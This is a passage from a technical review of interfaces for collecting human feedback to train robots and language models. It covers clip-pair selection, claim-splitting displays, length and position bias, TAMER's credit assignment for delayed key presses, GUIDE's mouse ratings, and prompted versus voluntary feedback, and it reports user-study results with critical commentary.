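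| Measure | CRED | Average guess | Random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Match with the intended reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Match with the intended reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

A match of 1 would mean the learned rewards rose and fell exactly in line with the intended ones. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random movements on accuracy in the coffee task.

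In tests with simulated raters, random movements were competitive with CRED in the delivery task. Random routes vary widely, partly because they do not have to reach the goal. A simulated rater can score any route exactly, but people found these routes hard to interpret. A designer who tests pair selection only on simulated raters could easily choose a method that confuses people.

The study is a limited guide to designing other tools. The researchers told participants what to prefer, so the study does not show how well the method works when people decide for themselves. The method also needs a simulator that can plan routes and a list of the features that might matter. All three methods used arrows, so the results do not show that arrows work better than video. An arrow shows where a robot went, but not whether it hesitated or moved too fast.

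### Pointing out what raters miss

Even with well-chosen pairs, raters have to find the differences themselves. FARPLS, the tool that Lyu and colleagues built, points some of them out. Before a session, software measures the 11 features in every clip and groups clips with similar measurements.

The tool uses these groups to order the pairs. Raters first see clips from groups they have not yet seen, so that they learn the range of the robot's behaviour early. This might help raters like one of the 12 people in the preliminary study, who treated knocking over a can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot could not pick it up again. He changed his priorities partway through, after seeing a robot pick one up. Once a rater has seen every group, the tool favours pairs that few people have labelled, and also takes account of how similar the clips are and how much earlier raters disagreed.

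Buttons below the videos mark key moments, such as each collision, the can's highest point, pick-up, and release. Hovering over a button shows a still picture, and clicking it plays those few seconds in a loop. If both clips contain the event, they loop together.

The screen also has a small chart for each clip, showing its most unusual feature. The software measures how far each feature is from the average for all clips, in standard deviations. If the average clip takes 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a clip that takes 5.5 seconds is three standard deviations from the average. The chart shows time if no other feature is further from its average. A red line marks this clip's value and a blue line marks the other clip's.

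The consistency monitor repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every ten. If the rater gives the same answer, a message praises them for being careful. Otherwise, the message asks whether they are tired and suggests a break. A progress bar shows ten steps rather than the number of pairs, because the researchers thought that number might overwhelm people.

The main study compared the 21 people who used the plain screen with another 21 who used FARPLS. Participants were 23 years old on average and rated their familiarity with robotics at 2 out of 5, so most were close to being non-experts. Each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats:

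| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency on the repeats | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own labels, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in self-consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. People using FARPLS took about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. They also found it easier to settle on criteria and felt better supported in spotting important features.

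Raters using the plain screen and raters using FARPLS gave almost the same answer when asked whether they might be overlooking details, averaging 4.00 and 3.90 respectively. But the plain-screen group had missed a good deal, so asking raters is a poor way to find out whether they have seen everything.

The gain in self-consistency is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it on the same ten repeated pairs that the monitor used for its messages. A person who receives a message after a familiar-looking pair may realise that pairs repeat and try to remember earlier answers. FARPLS also chose its own pairs, so the two groups saw different selections, and clips that differ clearly are easier to judge consistently. The study tested the whole tool at once, so its results cannot separate the effects of the buttons, the charts, the order and the messages.

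Consistent answers can still be wrong. The charts highlight what is unusual about a clip, which may not be what matters. A rater who had never thought about a robot's power use may start to weigh it because a red line on the screen draws attention to it. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about such preferences. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers, so their study does not show whether the extra consistency would lead to a better robot.

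### Comparing whole groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues) presents a groupwise tool that lets raters decide what to compare. The software measures how similar two movements are after stretching or compressing them in time, so that a slow hop can match a fast one. It then joins the most similar clips into small groups and merges those into larger ones until all the clips belong to one tree.

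The screen shows this tree as a set of rings. Each piece of the inner ring is one clip, and the pieces further out are larger and larger groups of clips. Clicking a piece opens its videos in a second panel, where the user compares two groups and can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other side. Coloured lines across the middle of the rings mark comparisons the user has made, and grey lines mark suggested ones.

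To choose its suggestions, the software trains three reward models and looks at how much their predictions vary. It gives each pair of groups a score:

score = variation between the groups / (size ratio × variation within the groups)

If the variation is 0.6 between the groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of equal size score 3. If one group is twice as large as the other, the score falls to 1.5. The formula therefore favours groups that are similar in size, vary little internally, and are hard for the reward models to rank against each other.

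One choice between groups produces several training pairs. A group of five clips and a group of three could give 15 pairs, but the software uses only five, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes with a tool that showed behaviours in pairs and 21 minutes with one that showed them in groups. They supplied 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% from pairs. The final policies earned an average reward of 1043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and the groupwise tool did better in seven of the ten sessions. With so few people, the researchers do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. The 86.7%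 increase is in training pairs, not decisions, so people did not necessarily judge almost twice as fast.

All ten users had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning and received 30 minutes of training on the tools, yet they still found pairs easier than groups. The person who trained the study's best robot did so using groups, but described that tool as more mentally demanding. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's summary, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, reports improvements of up to 60% and notes that there were few test subjects, but does not mention that they were experts. The result therefore does not show that novices could use the group tool.

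In a simulation by the same researchers, groups did worse than pairs when software chose the groups and both methods were limited to the same number of preferences. Groups did best when the simulated user explored the clips and chose comparisons that ranged from bad behaviour to good. That user knew the true score of every clip, whereas a novice would have to recognise the range by eye and might lose this advantage. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the tool for trained users and fewer than about 200 clips per round. For novices, a designer could have software pick pairs that cover the full range of behaviour.

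### Breaking text into claims

Two long answers create a similar problem for readers. A rater has to find the passages that deal with the same point, remember what each one says and decide which differences matter. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this work:

1. Software divides each answer into sentences, and GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain a single piece of information. A sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims: he has acted, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing a feature. The instructions tell the model to reuse the words of the original, though it sometimes changes a few.
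2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's question. The less relevant a claim is, the paler its text.
3. A third model looks for claims with similar meanings in the two answers. The screen joins them with a line, and GPT-4 supplies a keyword to label it.

The claims appear in two columns between the original answers. When the rater points at a claim, the screen highlights the claims linked to it in the other column. Pointing at a keyword highlights both claims and the passages they came from. Raters can sort the claims by relevance, or close the columns and read only the full answers.

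The 160 participants in the main study were native English speakers from Prolific, and nearly all had used ChatGPT. Each person judged which of two answers was more helpful, for five pairs with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. Label accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and DxHF took 18 seconds longer per judgement. Among the 138 participants who had not declared themselves fully certain, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 points.

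The gain of 4.7 points is substantial because both accuracies are close to the 50% that guessing would produce. By the measure used earlier for A-or-B answers, a judgement carries about 0.04 bits at 61.6% accuracy and about 0.08 at 66.3%. If the reference answers are right, DxHF roughly doubles the information in each judgement. The extra 18 seconds would then be worthwhile whenever a plain comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds, as it often will with long answers.

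The reference answers may be wrong, because they are themselves crowd labels, taken from a public set of comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those workers, and a careful rater who spotted an error that the earlier worker had missed would lose a point. The study also collected its 1,600 judgements on only ten pairs of answers, and a different ten might have given a different result.

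Shi and colleagues then recruited another 36 people to test which features helped. Each person judged three pairs with the full tool, three without the links and three without the fading:

| Version | Label accuracy | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

Out of 108 judgements per version, people gave about one fewer correct answer without the links and about four fewer without the fading. Differences this small could easily be chance. The usefulness ratings did vary significantly across the three versions, so the study is better evidence that people liked having both features than that either one improved their accuracy.

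The design suits questions where the content of an answer matters most. It works less well for judging tone, style or coherence, which belong to the text as a whole and are lost when software splits it into claims. One participant warned that a rater could analyse the parts without reading the whole answer. Others found the extra information distracting when the question was simple, so it makes sense to keep the columns closed until a rater asks for them, as Shi and colleagues did. The study left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, so it does not show that the tool helps novices with subjects they don't understand.

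### Length and position

A display can also lead raters to favour one answer for reasons that have little to do with its content. Recent evidence suggests that position biases human raters less than length does. In *Cheems* (2025), a project that collected preferences for Chinese language models, human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. They tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports almost no position bias among human judges of spoken conversations, but a clear length bias of 12.9%.

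The preference for length also depends on the language and the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human annotators in several languages, this preference was strongest in Hindi, where people chose the longer answer 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. Such figures don't separate bias from good judgment, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. To measure the bias alone, a study would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

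If software places each answer on the left or right at random, a rater's preference for the left helps both answers equally often, so it adds random error instead of a consistent bias. The tool should also record which side each answer was on. Repeating some pairs with the sides swapped then shows how often a rater chooses by position.

Length is part of the answer, so software cannot randomise it. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem of length bias by leaving out pairs of answers that differed by more than 30 words, so their results don't show whether splitting answers into claims reduces the bias or increases it. Splitting could reduce it because short claims remove the padding around a point, or increase it because a long answer produces a longer column of claims. A developer who discards such pairs from real training data loses whatever raters could have taught the model about the right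 length for an answer.

The other option is to measure the bias and allow for it. *Skewed Score* (2025) sets out a statistical model in which each grader, human or AI, has a separate length term. In simplified form:

P(grader picks A) = σ(quality gap + *b* × length gap)

As before, σ converts a number into a probability. If *b* is 0.5 for every 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), a grader will choose an answer that is 100 tokens longer than an equally good one 62% of the time, compared with half the time if *b* is zero. The model can allow for one chatbot being better than another overall. But if an individual answer is better because it is more complete, the length term may include some of that quality, so subtracting the whole term could penalise thorough answers.

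### How far software should help

AI models have their own biases when they judge answers, which matters if the display shows the models' judgements to raters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of news and other articles. They chose the longer summary in about 74% of the decided pairs, even though the two summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, includes 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose a long answer and people preferred a concise one.

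The clearest comparison comes from pairs that people rated as ties. When an AI judge in PRIMEAPE picked a winner in one of these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. But two of the smaller models favoured long answers slightly less than people did.

AI judges do not all have the same position bias. *PRIMEAPE* found that they favoured the answer shown first, for every criterion and language. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), they leaned towards the second. Moving the answer that people had chosen from first place to second raised the AI's agreement with them from 63.03% to 69.30%. A designer therefore needs to measure the bias on the model in use before correcting for it.

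AI can still help raters. As answers get longer and more technical, an unaided novice will miss more, and the DxHF and FARPLS studies both found that help improved at least one measure of quality. But if every rater receives the same help and the software fades an important claim for 20 people, they may all make the same mistake, and voting among them would then confirm it.

Shi and colleagues recognise this risk. They kept the claims in their original order, stayed close to the original wording and left the full answers on the screen. They also report that DxHF made people's choices less varied and brought them closer to the consensus. This could be because people read better or because the fading steered them all the same way, and the study did not separate these explanations. A follow-up could test this by deliberately fading an important claim in a few test pairs and counting how many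 raters still take it into account.

The risk grows as the software takes over more of the judgement. A button that replays a collision leaves the rater to decide whether the collision matters. Fading a claim goes further, because it suggests that the claim doesn't matter. A score or a recommended answer gives the rater a conclusion, which a tired rater may accept without looking at the evidence.

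In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers judged pairs of animations of a robot arm opening a window, giving 400 answers in a training run. Each animation appeared below its total score under the task's true reward. The researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and offered the score as a reference for pairs they found hard to judge. The researchers report that in some pairs most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy.

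This shows that the volunteers did not simply copy the number, but the size of its influence is unknown because no group judged the same clips without it. Any influence would probably be greatest in close pairs, where the researchers had invited the volunteers to use the number. It would also have made the human feedback look better than it was, since the volunteers could see the score that the method was supposed to do without.

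Outside a test, no true score exists, and showing the reward model's prediction instead can bias raters. Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, and a rater who can't decide picks A because its number is higher. Training treats the click as new human evidence and raises the prediction, so the next undecided rater sees a larger gap. The model becomes more confident without having learned anything about what people want. Kompatscher and colleagues hid the predicted rewards from their users to avoid influencing them. Their grey lines show only where the reward models disagree, so people can see where an answer would be useful without seeing which answer the models predict.

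If a tool needs to offer an opinion, it can ask for the rater's choice first, then show the AI's view and let the rater change their choice. Keeping both choices lets the developer count how often raters switch and check whether they switch towards the longer answer. This adds a second decision to every pair, so it may be enough to do it on a sample.

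## Capturing reactions while the agent acts

People who react while the agent is acting see each action only once, without the replays available to raters who compare clips. By the time they press a key, the agent has usually moved on, so the software has to infer which action they meant. It also has to interpret the times when they press nothing.

### How TAMER learns from a key press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER so that people who can't program could train an agent. The trainer has two keys, one for praise and one for criticism. As the agent acts, the software repeats four steps to update and use its model of the trainer's ratings:

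1. The software collects any rating the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is one, it compares the rating with the model's prediction and corrects the model by part of the difference.
3. The model predicts a rating for every action the agent could take next.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose a Tetris agent predicts that the trainer will rate piling a piece on a tower at 0.6 and filling a gap at 0.4, so it builds the tower. The trainer presses the criticism key, which counts as −1, or 1.6 below the prediction. If the model corrects a fifth of that error, its prediction for the tower falls to 0.28, and next time the agent fills the gap. The agent therefore tries new actions without random experimenting, as long as the trainer criticises the bad ones. But it may never find a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

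Most reinforcement learning agents add up the rewards they expect in the future. A TAMER agent considers only the next rating, because the trainer can take the future into account. A trainer who sees that a move will cause trouble three moves later can criticise it at once.

Nine people trained Tetris agents after two practice runs. By the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines, while the learning algorithms Knox and Stone used for comparison had cleared five at most. After thousands of games, some of those algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so human feedback gave a fast start but not the best final score. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way up a steep hill. The four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15, which is encouraging for non-experts, but four is a very small sample.

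### Matching a reaction to an action

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could easily rate each placement. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so several actions went by before a trainer could press a key. The software had to divide each rating among those actions.

TAMER does this with a guess about how long people take to react. The guess is a probability density *f*, which shows how likely each delay is. If the trainer reacts at time *t*, an action that started at *s* and ended at *e* receives:

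credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *t* − *e* to *x* = *t* − *s*

Each earlier action's credit is the probability that the reaction was about that action, and these credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set *f* to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that.

Suppose an agent starts a new action every half second, and the trainer presses a key at 10 seconds. If every reaction delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely, the press refers to something that happened between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds. Eight actions overlap that period. The seven that started between 6.0 and 9.0 seconds each fill half a second of the 3.8-second window, so each receives 0.5 / 3.8, or 13% of the credit. The action that started at 9.5 seconds overlaps the window by only 0.3 seconds and receives 8%.

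The action the trainer meant therefore gets about an eighth of the credit, and its neighbours get the rest. This can still work over many presses. A good action falls inside the window each time the trainer praises it, while the actions around it vary, so their undeserved praise and criticism tend to cancel out. If two actions always occur together, it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which one the trainer liked.

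TAMER multiplies the prediction for each action by its credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the rating. *Deep TAMER* corrects each prediction separately, using the credit as a weight:

penalty = credit × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

Deep TAMER also replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that reads the game screen. The network learned from each key press as soon as it arrived, and about every half second it learned again from a sample of stored presses, so a single reaction could be used more than once. In the 15-minute Bowling sessions described earlier, the average agent passed its trainers' own average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. This was a strong result in 2017, when leading algorithms still played Bowling badly after days of training, but the game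 is now mainly of historical interest as a test.

For a designer, the more useful finding is that agents did better when their training assumed delays spread evenly up to 4 seconds than when it assumed, as the original TAMER work suggested, that most delays were under a second. This comes from a small comparison in the same paper. The trainers had tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their reactions came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. By the formula above, actions in that period get just over half the credit under the even spread, but about 1% under the other assumption.

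Reaction time is therefore only part of the delay. People also wait for results, and how long they wait depends on the task.

### What happens when the assumed delay is wrong

A simpler method is to assume one fixed delay and move every rating back by that amount. In the half-second example, the effect depends on how long the trainer really took:

| True delay | Action the trainer meant | Its credit with a spread of 0.2–4 s | With a 1 s shift | With a 2 s shift |
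|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 9.0–9.5 s | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.8 s | 8.0–8.5 s | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.8 s | 7.0–7.5 s | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.8 s | 5.0–5.5 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fixed shift is precise if it matches the trainer's delay, but otherwise it gives all the credit to an action the trainer didn't mean. This matters more when the agent's behaviour changes quickly. If an agent alternates between five seconds of good behaviour and five seconds of bad, a shift that is wrong by one second mislabels 20% of the session. If it alternates every second, the same error reverses every label. Because the error is consistent, collecting more feedback doesn't cancel it out.

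Delays can also change during a session. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied people who supervised a simulated car and took the controls when it drove badly. Sometimes the supervisors didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers expect such delays to grow as a policy improves and people come to trust it.

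Late corrections show a robot how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. To measure the effect of delay, researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot on three equally large sets of corrections from a program that acted as the expert. The robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when the corrections came early, 3,714 when they came with an average delay and 3,343 when they came late.

Zhu and colleagues also asked the human supervisors how late they had been, using four levels from "a minor mistake" to "already crashed". On a simulated highway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of tests when training used these answers, and in 58% when it used the level of lateness the researchers had asked the supervisors to aim for. This suggests that people can give useful information about their own delays afterwards, even if they can't state them in seconds. The supervisors were experts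 who took control of the car, so the study doesn't show whether novices could judge how late their ratings were.

A designer can measure raters' reaction delays before training starts by putting a few obvious mistakes at known times into a practice session. If one person's delays are similar, a fixed shift or a narrow spread around the average delay makes sense. If the delays vary a lot, a wide spread is safer.

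### GUIDE: rating with the mouse

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced key presses with mouse position. The trainer moves the pointer within a rating window while watching the agent, and the software converts its position to a value at every step. The trainer can therefore express degrees of approval without stopping to choose a button. Zhang and colleagues argue that a steady stream of ratings also makes it reasonable to assume a constant feedback delay. Based on trials on themselves, they set this delay to 2 seconds for one task and 1 second for the other two.

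GUIDE adds the rating to the reward that the task already provides:

reward = human rating + task reward

In a maze, for example, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for finding the treasure. If the trainer gives a promising step 0.6, the agent receives −0.4 instead of −1, so it gets guidance long before it finds the treasure. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from the combined reward and, unlike TAMER, considers future rewards. *GUIDE* adds ratings to the task reward, whereas *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes the older methods as replacing the task reward with predicted human ratings. COACH, a third approach, treats a rating as a judgement of whether an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour.

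Because the two rewards are added, their sizes matter. If a generous trainer rated every step above 1, each extra step in the maze would increase the agent's total, and the agent would have no incentive to finish quickly. A designer should check the range of the ratings against the task reward before combining them.

While the trainer is rating, a second network learns to predict their ratings from what the agent sees and does. It trains on four in every five of the agent's attempts, and the software uses the fifth to check that it isn't just memorising. When the trainer leaves, this network rates the agent in their place.

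The study tested all this on 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms. Their only instruction was to assess how well the agent was doing. Each gave ten minutes of feedback per task, and the stand-in network then supplied another ten. There were three tasks:

- **Bowling.** The agent chose where to release the ball and when and how to curve it, and scored a point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure.** The agent searched a maze in which it could see only the areas it had already explored. Each attempt lasted up to 15 seconds.
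- **Hide-and-Seek.** The agent chased a moving opponent through a similar maze.

In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, including reinforcement learning without human input. This version of the game needed only one decision per roll and gave a score right after it, so human ratings could add little.

In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm without human feedback. GUIDE also matched the final results of ordinary reinforcement learning in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 people, it beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. After two minutes of feedback, agents in Find Treasure were exploring the maze faster than agents without a trainer, although this comparison used only the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests.

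The GUIDE study is some of the best evidence that untrained people can improve an agent in real time, because most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants and often included the researchers. It is much weaker evidence that a mouse works better than key presses. GUIDE agents received the task reward and Deep TAMER agents did not, so the difference in results could come from the reward, the input device or both. A fair test would combine key presses with the task reward in the same way. There is also reason to doubt the finer values that the mouse records, because *Pref-GUIDE* later reported that the same 50 people rated inconsistently.

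The evidence for the stand-in network is also limited. Zhang and colleagues show examples of sensible predictions on attempts the network had not seen, but they do not report a comparison with training that continued without it. A network that copies a trainer also copies the trainer's mistakes, and it has to rate later behaviour using what it learned from feedback on a less capable agent.

### Why some people trained better agents

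Before the training sessions, each participant took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, picked out a shape that could not be rotated to match another, found a piece that fitted a gap, and identified a maze from a video of someone moving through it.

People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of the link is unknown, because the paper reports a correlation coefficient outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The two shape puzzles were the best predictors overall. In Hide-and-Seek, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents, probably because their feedback came sooner after the action it referred to.

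The reflex result suggests a problem with the fixed shift. If the software assumes a one-second delay for everyone, it matches a slow person's ratings to the wrong moments, and that person may look like a poor judge because of the timing error. Measuring each person's delay might remove some of the difference, but the study did not test this.

Two of the three tasks were mazes, so it isn't surprising that scores on spatial puzzles predicted success, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of work. The result could also guide the display, since a clearer map or a slower agent may help people who struggle to follow movement through a maze. Slowing the agent is easy in a simulator, though it can change the nature of a fast task.

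### What silence means

A trainer who presses nothing may be satisfied, undecided, distracted or gone. TAMER therefore ignores silence and changes its model only when a rating arrives. This is safe, but it discards information if the trainer is silent on purpose.

User studies in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* found that some trainers press nothing when an action is right, while others press nothing when it is wrong. An algorithm that correctly interprets this lack of feedback can learn significantly faster. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) extended this work, which treats feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits.

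What a trainer's silence implies about an action depends on how often they praise and criticise. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common, and one trainer praises 80% of the good ones but criticises only 20% of the bad ones. When this trainer is silent, there is an 80% chance that the action was bad. If another trainer praises 20% of good actions and criticises 80% of bad ones, silence means an 80% chance that the action was good. If a third reacts to 30% of actions whatever their quality, silence gives no information about whether the action was good.

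The same person's silence can also mean different things at different times. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train agents on a version of Super Mario for *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Key presses rose early in the 15-minute session and then fell sharply. In the Tetris study, most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. Software that counted this late silence as approval of each action would have learned from people who were no longer rating.

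Zhu and colleagues' driving study shows how treating silence as approval can go wrong. One method treated the car's behaviour as good if it came well before any intervention. On the highway, every test of this method ended with the car crashing or leaving the road, compared with 85% for a method that learned only from corrections. The researchers blame late interventions, which meant that some dangerous driving was treated as good. On a roundabout, though, the method that used silence crashed slightly less often than the corrections-only method, at 30% against 36%.

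The interface can remove some of the doubt about what silence means. In the Mario study, trainers could press the space bar to switch between "training" and "not training", and the agent stopped learning while training was off. If people use such a switch, silence during training is more likely to be deliberate. The instructions should also tell raters what pressing nothing means. If neither is possible, it is safer to ignore silence.

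A mouse rating doesn't solve the problem, because the pointer always has a position. If a trainer looks away with the pointer on a high value, GUIDE keeps recording approval. A still pointer may mean steady approval or an absent trainer. A tool could pause the ratings when the pointer hasn't moved for some time and resume after a small movement.

### Faces, voices and brain signals

People show facial expressions without extra effort, so a camera might keep collecting feedback after they tire of pressing keys. To test this, Li and colleagues filmed their museum visitors. They told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their expressions, although it learned only from the key presses. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard of the family or friends training beside them.

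A neural network then used two seconds of video around each key press to classify it as praise or criticism. It was right 66% of the time for people who had neither the leaderboard nor the instruction to use their faces, 70% for those with only the instruction, 73% for those with only the leaderboard and 78% for those with both. Guessing would have been right about half the time. By the measure used earlier for A-or-B answers, an expression carried about 0.08 bits of information at 66% accuracy and 0.24 bits at 78%.

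The task was easier than real use would be. The network processed only moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish feedback from other expressions. The researchers note that someone may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent. They also used the recorded sessions to train agents on the network's predictions. In three of the four groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, where people had both the instruction and the leaderboard, agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 when they learned from the actual key presses, simplified to praise or criticism. The instruction also led people to exaggerate their expressions, so facial feedback takes more effort than it first appears to.

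Some evidence supports using more than the mouth and eyes. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics researcher describes an online game in which facial reactions, gaze and head position together predicted players' preferences "decently well".

Like a key press, a spoken "yes" or "no" doesn't identify the action it refers to. A phrase such as "too close to the laptop" does, so a longer delay could do less harm. But raters need time to think of such a phrase and say it, and the software has to separate comments to the agent from ordinary conversation.

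Brain signals are the fastest option. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a brain response to errors that appears within about half a second and is measured by electrodes on the scalp. The paper also notes that facial expressions and brain signals both need a classifier to turn them into praise or criticism, and that the classifier's mistakes add noise to the feedback.

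None of these studies compared all the channels on the same people and task, so parts of this comparison are judgement calls:

| Channel | Effort for the trainer | Delay | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | One press per judgement; people tire of it | At least 0.2 s; 2–4 s if they wait for a result | Which action, and what silence means |
| Mouse position | Constant attention, but no buttons to choose | 1–2 s in the *GUIDE* researchers' own trials | Whether a still pointer is a rating |
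| Voice | Low for single words, higher for explanations | Time to find and say the words | Whether the person is talking to the agent |
| Face | Almost none, unless asked to exaggerate | Varies; most expressions last 0.5–4 s | Whether the agent caused the expression |
| Brain signals | Wearing electrodes | Under about 0.5 s | Whether the classifier has read the signal correctly |

For most non-experts, keys or a mouse are the sensible choice. A camera could still help with a simpler job, such as checking whether the trainer is looking at the screen when the ratings stop.

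### From the screen to a physical robot

Almost all of this evidence comes from people watching a screen, and recent work with physical robots has changed that little. In the user study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated robot arm and corrected it in ordinary language, and its learned reward changed after each correction. The study used a simulation for safety, because some of the methods it compared made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the corrections with expert demonstrations and tested them on a real arm.

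Other 2026 studies put people beside real robot arms but asked them to demonstrate the task rather than rate the robot as it moved. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) recruited nurses, therapists, relatives and others who care for older adults to teach a pair of arms over up to three visits. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collected corrective demonstrations at a tabletop. Both show that people can work close to a robot while it learns, but neither measures how quickly or accurately they react to it.

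People working with a robot may also be unable to use a rating tool because their hands or eyes are occupied. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied feedback from people working with a robot and notes that they have to switch attention from the physical task to give feedback. It concludes that moving to more realistic virtual reality or to a physical set-up will require new feedback interfaces.

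Until better evidence exists, a designer could start training in simulation and measure people's delays again once they are next to the robot, where they may react differently. The robot also needs an emergency stop separate from the criticism key, because the software can correct for a criticism that arrives two seconds late, but a stop command has to work at once.

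## Deciding when feedback is asked for

An interface can prompt raters for feedback or let them give it whenever they want. Raters who compare clips answer each question as it appears, while TAMER's trainers press a key when they have a reaction. The choice affects which behaviour gets feedback and which raters give it.

### How each approach skews the data

Suppose a robot makes 900 good moves and 100 bad ones. A rater who is free to comment at any time reacts to 5% of the good moves and 30% of the bad ones. The software receives 45 pieces of praise and 30 of criticism, so 40% of the feedback is negative even though only 10% of the moves were bad. This feedback helps find faults but overstates how common they are.

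If the software instead requests feedback on 100 moves picked at random, about ten honest answers will be negative. That matches the true rate, but raters report only ten bad moves rather than 30. A busy rater may also click thumbs up just to close the window.

How often people volunteer feedback depends on the task. In an example from *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), chatbot users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open conversation, however satisfied they are. When people give feedback can also depend on how capable the system looks. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), people correct a robot earlier when it seems more competent, and sometimes correct it when it needs no correction. Zhu and colleagues expected people to react later as they came to trust a car, so a designer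 can't assume either pattern.

### Prompted and voluntary raters beside a robot

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their 44 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted objects by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots.

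A pop-up window showed the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up and a thumbs down as possible answers. For 21 people, the window appeared after every third crate that reached the conveyor. The other 23 could open it at any time by pressing a button on the controller. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about their workload and how safe and in control they had felt.

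| Average per person | Prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |
| Negative responses (approximate) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The prompted group responded more often than the voluntary group, with no credible difference in workload or time spent on each response. But the voluntary group gave about twice as many thumbs down.

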